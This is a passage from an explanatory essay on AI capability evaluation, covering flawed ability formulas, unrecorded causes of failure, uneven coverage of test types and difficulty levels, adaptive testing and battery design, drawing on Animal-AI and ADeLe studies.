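If there is no screen, the last term is 0 and removes the effect. The tester can then enter any number for greenness.

### The switch for object permanence

Object permanence needs a more complicated switch because its scale runs from 0 to 48.4 instead of from 0 to 1. The brackets in the published formula do not balance, but the accompanying description gives

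margin = 48.4 − (48.4 − (ability − 4 × places)) × hidden

object permanence performance = memory performance × σ(margin)

where *hidden* is 1 if something hides the reward and 0 if nothing does. When it is 1, the two 48.4s cancel, leaving the ability minus four times the number of hiding places. When it is 0, the margin is 48.4 for every agent, and σ(48.4) is almost exactly 1. The switch therefore removes object permanence ability from the calculation, as intended.

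The switch does not apply to memory, so the memory term remains even when the reward is never hidden. Memory performance is σ(memory ability − time out of sight), and the time is then 0. An agent with the maximum memory ability of 4.4 seconds has a memory performance of 99 percent, compared with 88 percent for an ability of 2 seconds and 50 percent for an ability of 0. The formula therefore predicts that an agent with no memory will fail about half of the instances in which the reward stays visible, even if the agent is otherwise perfect.

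This contradicts the main text of the paper, where Burden and colleagues write that object permanence performance is 1 when there is no screen. Moving memory inside the switch would fix the problem:

object permanence performance = 1 − (1 − memory performance × σ(ability − 4 × places)) × hidden

The choice of formula also affects the estimates. Under the published formula, ignoring noise, an agent with the maximum memory is about 900 times as likely as one with none to pass ten tasks in a row in which nothing is hidden. The tester would conclude that an agent that passed them has a good memory, even though the tasks don't require any. Under the corrected formula, the ten passes would leave the memory estimate unchanged.

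The program that produced the results may have used a different formula. Some of the published estimates exceed the stated limits, such as 4.8 for memory on a scale that should end at 4.4. Memory had the smallest typical error of the seven abilities, so any harm was probably limited.

### Demands of zero

On the plain success curve, a demand of zero is just a very low demand, so a system with an ability of 1 would have only a 73 percent chance of success on a question that makes no demand on that ability. Prunty and colleagues avoid this by setting the margin for a capability to zero when a question has level 0 for it, so that the capability drops out.

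How an unneeded capability drops out depends on the rule for combining margins. With averaging, a margin of zero adds nothing to the sum, and the researchers divide by the number of capabilities the question requires. With the soft minimum, a margin of zero would add e⁰ = 1, so the sum must leave out unneeded capabilities altogether. The published formula does not make this explicit.

Suppose a question requires two of the eight capabilities, the system has a margin of 2 on both, and the model's constant is zero. Leaving the other six out of the sum gives an 88 percent chance of success. Including them but still dividing by two gives 24 percent, a mistake that anyone writing a new program from the formula could easily make.

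Raters also have to judge whether a question requires a capability at all. If one rating model gives a question 0 for planning and the other gives it 1, the average of 0.5 looks like agreement that the question requires very little planning, even though the ratings differ on whether it requires any. Raters could instead decide first whether the question requires the capability, and choose a level only if it does.

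### When the cause of failure is not recorded

A presence switch doesn't help if nobody has recorded the dimension. The 2023 blind test, in which one team invented agents for the other to diagnose, shows what can happen in that case.

Agent 8 passed 10 percent of instances in which the screen's greenness was above 200, and 95 percent of the rest. Its overall success rate of 88 percent implies that about one instance in twelve had such a screen. The layout, which did not include colour, estimated the agent's lava ability at 0.93, and Team B concluded that the agent had a slight weakness with lava.

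Burden and colleagues suggest that this was a chance result. Alternatively, very green screens may have been more common in arenas with lava. If 12 percent of arenas with lava and 4 percent of the others had one, the agent would pass 84.8 percent of the first group and 91.6 percent of the second, a ratio of 0.93, which is the same as the estimated lava ability. Counting how often lava and very green screens occurred together would show whether this explanation is plausible.

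The layout also predicted agent 8's performance slightly worse than the agent's average success rate did (Brier scores of 0.109 and 0.103). A tester who knew which screens were very green could have scored about 0.05.

Agent 14 confused hiding places that looked alike. Such hiding places were more common in the cup and grid tasks, which also have ramps, and the layout estimated the agent's ramp ability at only 0.75.

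Agent 23 passed the basic tasks and all the cup tasks but failed everything else. The layout did not include task type, so it inferred from the failures that the agent lacked object permanence and had trouble with platforms. Burden and colleagues consider this a reasonable mistake, because the cup tasks are the only object permanence tasks without platforms. How wrong the layout was about object permanence is also debatable, since an agent that can find a reward behind a wall but not in a hole hardly has a general understanding that hidden things still exist. The layout was more clearly wrong about platforms, because nothing in the agent's design made them difficult.

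The layout nevertheless predicted agent 23's results almost perfectly, because within this battery knowing whether a task had a platform was nearly as good as knowing its type. On a new cup task with a platform, the layout would probably predict failure and the agent would pass.

Burden and colleagues compare the errors for all 30 agents with those for the 13 whose rules used only features in the layout. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the implied errors for the other 17. All abilities are on a scale from 0 to 1.

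| Ability | All 30 agents | 13 agents with only included features | Other 17 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Platforms | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Ramps | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Flat ground | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Lava | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Memory | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Vision | 0.16 | 0.24 | Under 0.1 |

The error for object permanence is almost three times as large when an agent's behaviour depends on something outside the layout. But the two groups also differ in other ways, since agents that have object permanence only in certain tasks are harder to describe with a single number, whatever the tester records. For vision, the errors are smaller when behaviour depends on something outside the layout. A cleaner test would add colour and task type to the layout and analyse the same 30 agents again.

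### Atypicality, volume and unguessability

Zhou and colleagues tried to anticipate hidden causes when they designed ADeLe, by including three dimensions that are not abilities.

*Atypicality* measures how unlikely a question is to have appeared on the internet, in textbooks or in other tests. A model may answer a familiar question from memory, which makes its reasoning look better than it is. The rating is only an estimate, because GPT-4o rates how familiar the question seems without checking any model's training data.

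*Volume*, which is based on how long a task takes, accounts for errors that build up. A model that gets each simple addition right 95 percent of the time will get ten in a row right only about 60 percent of the time, which could make it look bad at arithmetic.

*Unguessability* is the chance that a guess will be wrong. It adapts an idea from item response theory, in which some models include a parameter for the chance of passing without the relevant ability.

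Zhou and colleagues tested what the three dimensions contributed by training their predictor once without them and once with only them. As before, a score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Questions to predict | All 19 dimensions | Without these three | Only these three |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.827 | 0.742 |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.810 | 0.798 | 0.701 |
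| From benchmarks left out of training | 0.747 | 0.731 | 0.644 |

Leaving them out makes the predictions only slightly worse on average, but the effect is larger for some models. On new benchmarks, the score for Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct drops from 0.818 to 0.770, while the score for o1-mini rises from 0.728 to 0.736. Unguessability is also among the six dimensions that contribute most to the full predictor.

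The last column is more surprising, because the predictor does much better than chance from only a question's familiarity, length and guessability. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that benchmarks contain leaked questions, bundles of easy tasks and easily guessed answers. That is probably part of the explanation, but atypicality and volume also correlate strongly with most of the other demands. Hard problems tend to be unusual and take a long time, so these two dimensions can predict failure even in a benchmark without those defects. The results therefore don't show how much of a model's success comes from memorised questions.

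### Looking for a dimension nobody thought of

Burden and colleagues recommend watching for high uncertainty as a warning sign. This would have alerted a tester to agent 23, whose object permanence estimate of 33 had a standard deviation of 11, but not to agent 8. Agent 8's lava estimate had a standard deviation of only 0.02, and the layout estimated its noise level at 0.01.

Examining the unexpected failures would have been more useful. Under the rules that generated agent 8's results, about 60 percent of its failures involved very green screens, although only about 8 percent of instances had one. A tester who compared failures with successes on every property in the arena files, including those that should not matter, would probably have noticed this pattern. With hundreds of properties to compare, some will correlate with failure by chance, so the tester should test any pattern they find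 on new instances.

This method would not have found the problem with agent 23, because the layout left almost no failures unexplained. To find it, the tester has to look for properties that always occur together, such as cup tasks and the absence of platforms, and build instances that separate them. Where possible, the tester should vary such properties independently from the start. If a program chooses screen colours at random, very green screens will be concentrated in arenas with lava only by chance. An agent that does badly on green screens will still fail unexpectedly, but the tester will be less likely to blame lava.

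For written questions, a tester can compare predictions based on the recorded dimensions with those of a flexible predictor that reads the full text. If the text predicts success much better, it must contain something useful that the dimensions leave out. In ADeLe, the two were almost equal on familiar tasks. The largest gap in favour of the text was for DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, with 0.797 for the text and 0.781 for the dimensions. This is reassuring, but a dimension could still be missing if the text-based predictor also failed to pick it up.

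Some failures result from chance rather than an unrecorded dimension. Zhou and colleagues point out that many language models give different answers to the same question, and no further description of the question could remove that variation. Repeating questions can distinguish chance from an unrecorded dimension. Suppose two questions have identical ratings on every dimension, and a model attempts each one ten times and passes half of the twenty attempts. If it passes five attempts at each question, chance may be a sufficient explanation. If it passes all ten attempts at one and fails all ten at the other, the questions almost certainly differ in some unrecorded way that affects the model's performance.

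## How uneven coverage of instances and levels distorts results

A tester who has recorded every relevant dimension can still draw wrong conclusions if the battery has hundreds of instances of one kind and a few dozen of another. The object permanence battery that Burden and colleagues used has 359 cup tests, 191 grid tests and 36 chick tests in which the reward is hidden.

Suppose an agent passes every cup and grid test but fails every chick test. It passes 550 of the 586 tests, or 94 percent. If the tester instead averages the pass rates for the three types (100, 100 and 0 percent), the agent scores 67 percent. The first figure is the agent's chance of passing a test picked at random from this battery, and the second is its chance if somebody first picks a type at random and then a test of that type. But most readers would take 94 percent to mean good object permanence with occasional failures,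 and 67 percent to mean a serious gap.

### Why the rarest tests mattered most

The two "fraudsters" in the blind test were close to this example. They simply went to where they had last seen the reward. This strategy finds the reward in the cup and grid tests but takes the agent into lava in the chick tests.

The two fraudsters passed 99 and 94 percent of all instances. Chick tests make up less than 2 percent of the battery's 2,188 instances, so an agent could fail them all and still pass 98 percent overall. The layout's estimates of object permanence were as high for the fraudsters as for the invented agent that passed everything.

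The chick tests contained almost all the evidence against this estimate. Suppose an agent with object permanence passes 95 percent of tests of every type, while a fraudster passes 95 percent of cup and grid tests but only 5 percent of chick tests. The 550 cup and grid results are equally likely from either agent, so they don't help tell the two apart. A single failed chick test is 19 times as likely to come from the fraudster, and two failures are 361 times as likely. A tester comparing these two explanations would need only a handful of chick tests.

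The layout did not allow that comparison because it had a single object permanence ability for all three types of test and did not record each test's type. There were so few chick tests that the layout could fit nearly all the results without explaining the failures.

### Bias and imprecision

Having few instances of one type makes an estimate imprecise but does not bias it if the tester's model is correct. Suppose a tester estimates a separate pass rate for each type, and an agent passes half the tests of each. The 95 percent margin of error is about 5 percentage points for the cup tests, 7 for the grid tests and 16 for the chick tests. The tester can see from the margin that the estimate for the chick tests is rough, and can improve it by running more of them.

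If the tester's model of the agent is wrong, the most common type of test has the most influence on the estimate. The fraudster passes 95 percent of cup and grid tests but 5 percent of chick tests. If the tester assumes one pass rate for all three, the estimate will be about 89 percent. If the numbers of cup and chick tests were swapped, it would be about 40 percent, even though the agent is the same. Neither figure matches the agent's pass rate on any type of test.

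More data of the same kind makes this worse. With ten times as many tests of each type, the estimate would still be 89 percent, but its margin of error would shrink from 2.5 points to 0.8. Prunty and colleagues say their method shows sparse coverage as wider uncertainty. This is an advantage over a bare average, but it protects only against imprecision. The uncertainty is calculated assuming the model is right, so it can be very small even when the model is wrong, as it was for the fraudsters.

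### When nothing is hard enough

Coverage of levels matters as much as coverage of types. If a system passes every instance, the tester learns that its ability is well above the hardest one, but not how far above. On the success curve, the typical error of an ability estimate is

standard error = 1 / √(sum of *p* × (1 − *p*) over all instances)

where *p* is the chance of success on each instance. The product *p* × (1 − *p*) is largest when success and failure are equally likely. Here is the error for 100 instances that all have the same margin, in the units of the ability scale:

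| Margin (ability minus demand) | Chance of success | Standard error | Equally informative number of instances at zero margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.20 | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 | 79 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.47 | 18 |
| 5 | 99% | 1.23 | 3 |

A hundred questions that are far too easy or far too hard provide about as much information as three at the right level.

The Animal-AI Olympics had this ceiling. Its five best entrants passed 99 percent of the 69 instances that Burden and colleagues analysed. The layout put their navigation abilities between 4.75 and 4.88 on a scale that ends at 5.3, the greatest distance in the tests. One of them might be a much better navigator than the others, but these tasks could not show it.

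ADeLe also has a ceiling, since the best models in the study still answered some questions correctly at level 5, the highest on the scale. To estimate ability in such cases, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point to each curve, with zero success at level 20, and give it half of the total weight in the fit. This prevents absurdly high estimates, but it can't determine where a strong model's limit is. Suppose a model answers 90 percent of questions correctly at level 5. A curve with the standard steepness would put its ability at 7.2, while one half as steep would put it at 9.4. Both curves are practically at zero by level 20, and at level 3 they predict 99 and 96 percent, so neither the artificial point nor easier questions would do much to distinguish them.

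The remedy is to write harder questions. Zhou and colleagues point out that adding questions at level 7 or 8 should barely change the estimates for older models, which would fail nearly all of the new questions. But by their rule of thumb, only one person in a million could answer a level 7 question, so it will be hard to find people to write and check such questions.

The weakest models have the opposite problem. ADeLe has few questions easy enough for Babbage-002, which answers only 10 percent of the battery correctly.

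### What benchmarks claim to measure

Testers usually build batteries from existing benchmarks, so the batteries have the same gaps. Zhou and colleagues used their demand ratings to check whether the benchmarks in ADeLe measure what their designers claim. They looked for benchmarks that lack *sensitivity*, meaning they don't include the full range of levels for the ability they are supposed to measure, and benchmarks that lack *specificity*, meaning they also make demands on other abilities.

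Many benchmarks had at least one of these faults. The reasoning section of LiveBench, for example, is meant to test only logical and spatial reasoning, but it also makes considerable demands on other abilities. Several benchmarks, including one that uses questions from the GRE and GMAT admissions tests, make such low demands on all abilities that the researchers suspect they are too easy.

The *ADELE technical blog* uses this audit to give each of 14 benchmarks a percentage. SciBench, a set of university science problems, scores highest at 40 percent. Omni-Math scores 33 percent, ChemLLMBench 25 percent, and nine benchmarks zero. The blog does not define the percentage, but the figures are consistent with dividing the number of abilities a benchmark is both claimed and found to measure by the number it is either claimed or found to measure. For SciBench that would be two out of five.

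These scores make the benchmarks look worse than they are. The civil service exam questions score zero for testing logical reasoning, their stated purpose, even though answering them takes logic. There can also be good reasons to keep a test within a narrow range of difficulty. For example, an exam that only has to separate passing from failing candidates works best with most of its questions near the pass mark.

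One model's results show how uneven sampling can distort a score. Zhou and colleagues compare four benchmarks that are all supposed to test reasoning, using a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The model scored 90.5 percent on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and 13.3 percent on the hard half of OlymMATH, which contains olympiad problems. A "reasoning score" based on nine GSM8K questions for every OlymMATH question would be 83 percent, but it would be 21 percent if the proportions were reversed.

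The other two results show the effect of poor specificity. The model scored 61.8 percent on the easier half of OlymMATH and 59.1 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPQA demands less reasoning than the easier OlymMATH problems, but also a lot of scientific knowledge. Anyone who treated both scores as measures of reasoning would wrongly conclude that GPQA demands more reasoning.

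### How much a different selection changes scores and rankings

In *Benchmark Transparency*, Kovatchev and Lease (2024) varied the selection of questions to measure how much it matters. They used the results of 125 models on SQuAD, where a model answers a question by picking out words from a passage, and 10 models on MNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

They scored every question on six features, including its difficulty, its length, and how much the writers of the reference answers disagreed about it. They then sorted the questions by each feature in turn and divided them into ten test sets. For difficulty, for example, the first set contained the easiest tenth of the questions and the last contained the hardest tenth. They also drew 200 random test sets of the same size to see how much scores vary by chance.

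| Questions sorted by | Typical change in score, SQuAD | Typical change in score, MNLI | Test sets with a significantly different ranking, SQuAD | Test sets with a significantly different ranking, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 12.5 points | 21.0 points | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Disagreement between people | 6.6 | 7.7 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Length | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Random selection | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 of 10 | 0.5 of 10 |

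The changes in score are less surprising than they look. Nobody would publish only the hardest tenth of a benchmark's questions. The researchers also measured difficulty with BERT, a language model that resembles many of those tested, so scores were likely to fall on the questions BERT found hard.

The changes in ranking are better evidence of a problem, because they can happen only if harder questions lower some models' scores more than others'. Kovatchev and Lease give the example of two models that both score 90 on the whole of SQuAD, although one is better on the easy questions and the other on the hard ones.

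The mix of easy and hard questions can determine which model ranks first on a leaderboard. Suppose model X passes 95 percent of easy questions and 30 percent of hard ones, while model Y passes 85 and 50 percent. If 80 percent of the questions are easy, X leads by 82 percent to 78. If half are easy, Y leads by 67.5 to 62.5. The models tie when two-thirds of the questions are easy, with X ahead above that share and Y ahead below it.

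Kovatchev and Lease also found that knowing the mix helps predict each model's score on questions about a new topic. They first predicted that the score would stay the same, then adjusted the prediction for how the new questions differed on the six features. The adjustment reduced the average error from 5.9 to 4.1 points on SQuAD and from 2.1 to 0.9 on MNLI.

### Giving rare instances more weight

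The easiest remedy is to keep the same instances and give the rare ones more weight. To give the three types of object permanence test equal influence, a tester would count each chick test about ten times as much as each cup test.

This makes the result less precise, because the average now depends heavily on 36 tests. For an agent that passes half the tests of each type, the margin of error rises from 4 points to 6. The 586 weighted tests give only about as much information as 251 tests divided equally between the types.

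ADeLe's questions are also unevenly spread. The largest group behind the curves for applied science has 4,140 questions, while the smallest group for understanding other minds has 13. As a compromise, Zhou and colleagues fit each curve by giving equal weight to every level with at least 100 questions and progressively less weight to levels with fewer. With 13 questions, a pass rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of 27 points, so at full weight a few lucky answers could shift the whole curve.

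To catch fraudsters, Burden and colleagues suggest giving the chick tests the most weight whenever an agent does well on everything else. This would probably have alerted Team B, but it works only if the tester already suspects the shortcut and knows which tests expose it. It also leaves the model unchanged. If the layout has one object permanence ability, giving the chick tests more weight would lower the estimate of that ability, and a fraudster with no object permanence might be rated as middling. A tester who suspects the shortcut would do better to add it to the layout as a possible explanation, or at least to report the chick results separately.

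### Making more of the rare instances

In a virtual arena, a tester can write a program that generates equal numbers of new chick tests and cup tests. The program can vary the width of the wall, the length of the darkness, and whether the reward veers left or right.

New instances are only useful if they differ in ways that matter. Suppose a tester creates 360 chick tests by making ten slight variations on each of 36 layouts, and the results within each group of ten have a correlation of 0.5. The standard formula for grouped samples is

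effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

where *n* is the number of tests, *m* the number in each group and *r* the correlation. It gives 360 / 5.5, so the new tests are worth about 65 independent ones. Language-model benchmarks have similar clusters. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Siska and colleagues, who found that models' results on different questions are correlated in systematic ways, and that taking this into account can change the rankings on major benchmarks.

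Removing surplus written questions is often easier than filling gaps in coverage. Zhou and colleagues made a smaller version of their battery, ADeLe-Light, mostly by dropping questions that made the same demands as others. It gave nearly the same ability profiles for all 15 models, so a large part of the full battery adds little to them.

### Choosing instances near a system's limit

Adaptive testing avoids instances that are much too easy or too hard for the system. The tester starts with an instance of medium difficulty, gives a harder one after a pass and an easier one after a failure, and updates the ability estimate each time. Most instances therefore end up close to the system's limit, where each result is most informative. For agents such as Juohmaru, whose navigation estimate was very uncertain, Burden and colleagues recommend a move towards this approach by selecting instances by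 difficulty instead of analysing all of them.

Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tried adaptive testing on language models in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025). They used item response theory to estimate the difficulty of existing benchmark questions, then chose each question to suit the model they were testing. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, this method used one-fiftieth as many questions as random selection and gave more valid and more stable results. Choosing questions adaptively made the results more stable, and replacing the percentage of correct answers with an ability estimate made them more valid.

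Raw scores from adaptive tests are not comparable across models. A strong model gets harder questions than a weak one, so both may pass about half. Any comparison depends on the difficulty scale being accurate.

An adaptive test could also have missed the fraudsters. If a chick test counts as having two hiding places, its layout has a demand of 8, compared with 44 for a test with eleven. Once an agent had succeeded with eleven hiding places, the program would skip the chick tests as far too easy. Educational testers guard against this by requiring adaptive exams to include a minimum number of questions on every topic. A battery similarly needs a minimum number of tasks of each type.

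### A battery built to a target

Prunty and colleagues planned the coverage of their workplace battery by having GPT-4o rate 200 questions from each candidate benchmark, then setting a target number of questions for each level. The targets gave 70 percent of the weight to the distribution observed in the benchmarks and 30 percent to a flat distribution with equal numbers at every level.

Suppose 2 percent of the observed questions are at level 4, and the flat part of the target is divided equally among the six levels from 0 to 5. The target for level 4 is then 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 16.7, or 6.4 percent, about three times its natural share. Level 5 would have a target of 5 percent even if the benchmarks contained no level 5 questions, and the researchers could not meet that target only by selecting from existing questions.

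The finished battery is still concentrated at the low levels:

| Capability | Questions that require it | Levels 1 and 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integration and control | 100% | 84% | 15% | 1% | 0% |
| Language | 100% | 97% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Semantic memory | 99% | 83% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Planning and simulation | 94% | 89% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Instrumental reasoning | 92% | 93% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
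| Episodic memory | 50% | 94% | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| Social cognition | 42% | 92% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Object permanence | 36% | 87% | 6% | 7% | 0% |

The last four columns show percentages of the questions that require the capability. Some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding. Prunty and colleagues attribute the empty top level to the benchmarks they used. Their averaging probably also contributed, because a question that requires level 5 working memory but only level 3 for the capabilities merged with it ends up below level 4.

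The estimates for object permanence are among the most certain, even though the fewest questions require it. Their average standard deviation is 0.15, compared with 0.37 for semantic memory, which nearly every question requires. The shortage of hard questions may explain this difference. Estimated abilities are low for object permanence, so many questions are close to the systems' limits. For semantic memory, five of the six systems have estimates between 5.7 and 6.3, but the hardest questions are at level 4. The rule for combining capabilities probably adds to the difference, because it gives the most influence to a system's weakest capability on each question.

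The researchers also limited each benchmark to 10 percent of the battery when selecting questions, but FANToM rose to 11 percent after they removed some benchmarks that they couldn't score automatically. The limit doesn't prevent several similar benchmarks from making up a large share together. FANToM, OpenToM and BigToM all test theory of mind and together supply a quarter of the questions, while MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 academic and professional subjects, supplies 1 percent.

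Better coverage would not have fixed the battery's poor estimates of overall levels. The correlation between true and estimated values was 0.12 when each simulated system had its own constant and 0.98 when all the systems shared one. With a shared constant, the researchers picked the more suitable of two systems for a task 90 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent, barely better than chance, with separate constants.

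Adding questions at every level would not help, because the constant could still offset any error in the overall level. Only a question that required no capability could reveal the constant directly, but every question in the battery requires some language.

### Mirroring real use or covering every level

Testers disagree about what counts as good coverage. Some want a battery to mirror the tasks a system will meet in use, so that the average score predicts the system's performance on them. Others want equal coverage of every level, so that the battery can locate a system's limits.

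The argument for mirroring is that it needs very few assumptions and doesn't require anyone to rate task demands or fit a curve. If a company draws 1,000 tasks at random from its own work and a system passes 86 percent, it should pass about 86 percent of similar tasks next month.

Zhou and colleagues reply that this no longer suits general-purpose AI. People use the same language model for a growing variety of tasks, too many for any fixed benchmark to represent. A battery that matches one company's work may poorly predict how well a model will do another's.

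Suppose a system passes 95, 80, 40 and 10 percent of tasks at levels 1 to 4. Company A's tasks are mostly easy (70, 20, 8 and 2 percent at the four levels), and company B's are mostly hard (10, 20, 40 and 30 percent). The system would pass 86 percent of A's tasks and 45 percent of B's. A tester can estimate both figures from either kind of battery by measuring the pass rate at each level and weighting it by the company's mix. With 1,000 instances, the margins of error are:

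| Battery | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrors company A's tasks | ±1.8 points | ±5.9 points |
| 250 instances at each level | ±2.2 points | ±2.9 points |

The even battery is slightly less precise for company A and about twice as precise for company B. Its raw average, 56 percent, would mislead both companies, so a tester who chooses even coverage has to publish the pass rate at each level.

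This calculation favours even coverage, but it assumes that a level 3 task in the battery is as hard for the system as a level 3 task at the company. If the company's tasks are harder in some way that the ratings miss, reweighting will give the wrong answer, while a random sample of the company's own tasks will not. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on how much of the difficulty of real tasks the ratings capture. ADeLe's ratings predict success on unfamiliar benchmarks fairly well, but clearly less well than on familiar ones, so they capture much of that difficulty but not all of it.

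Seventy percent of the blend that Prunty and colleagues chose mirrors benchmarks rather than workplaces, so it is less of a compromise between the two positions than it looks. They say that suitable collections of rated workplace tasks don't exist for most jobs, and they expect real tasks to be more complex and varied than test questions. Their battery therefore can't show how well either approach would predict performance at work.

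A company could test this at little cost. It could use an evenly spread battery to predict a system's pass rate on the company's own work, then have the system attempt a hundred tasks drawn at random from that work. If the prediction is close, the company can reuse the battery when its mix of tasks changes. If the system does much worse than predicted, the company can check the unexpected failures for a demand that the battery does not cover.
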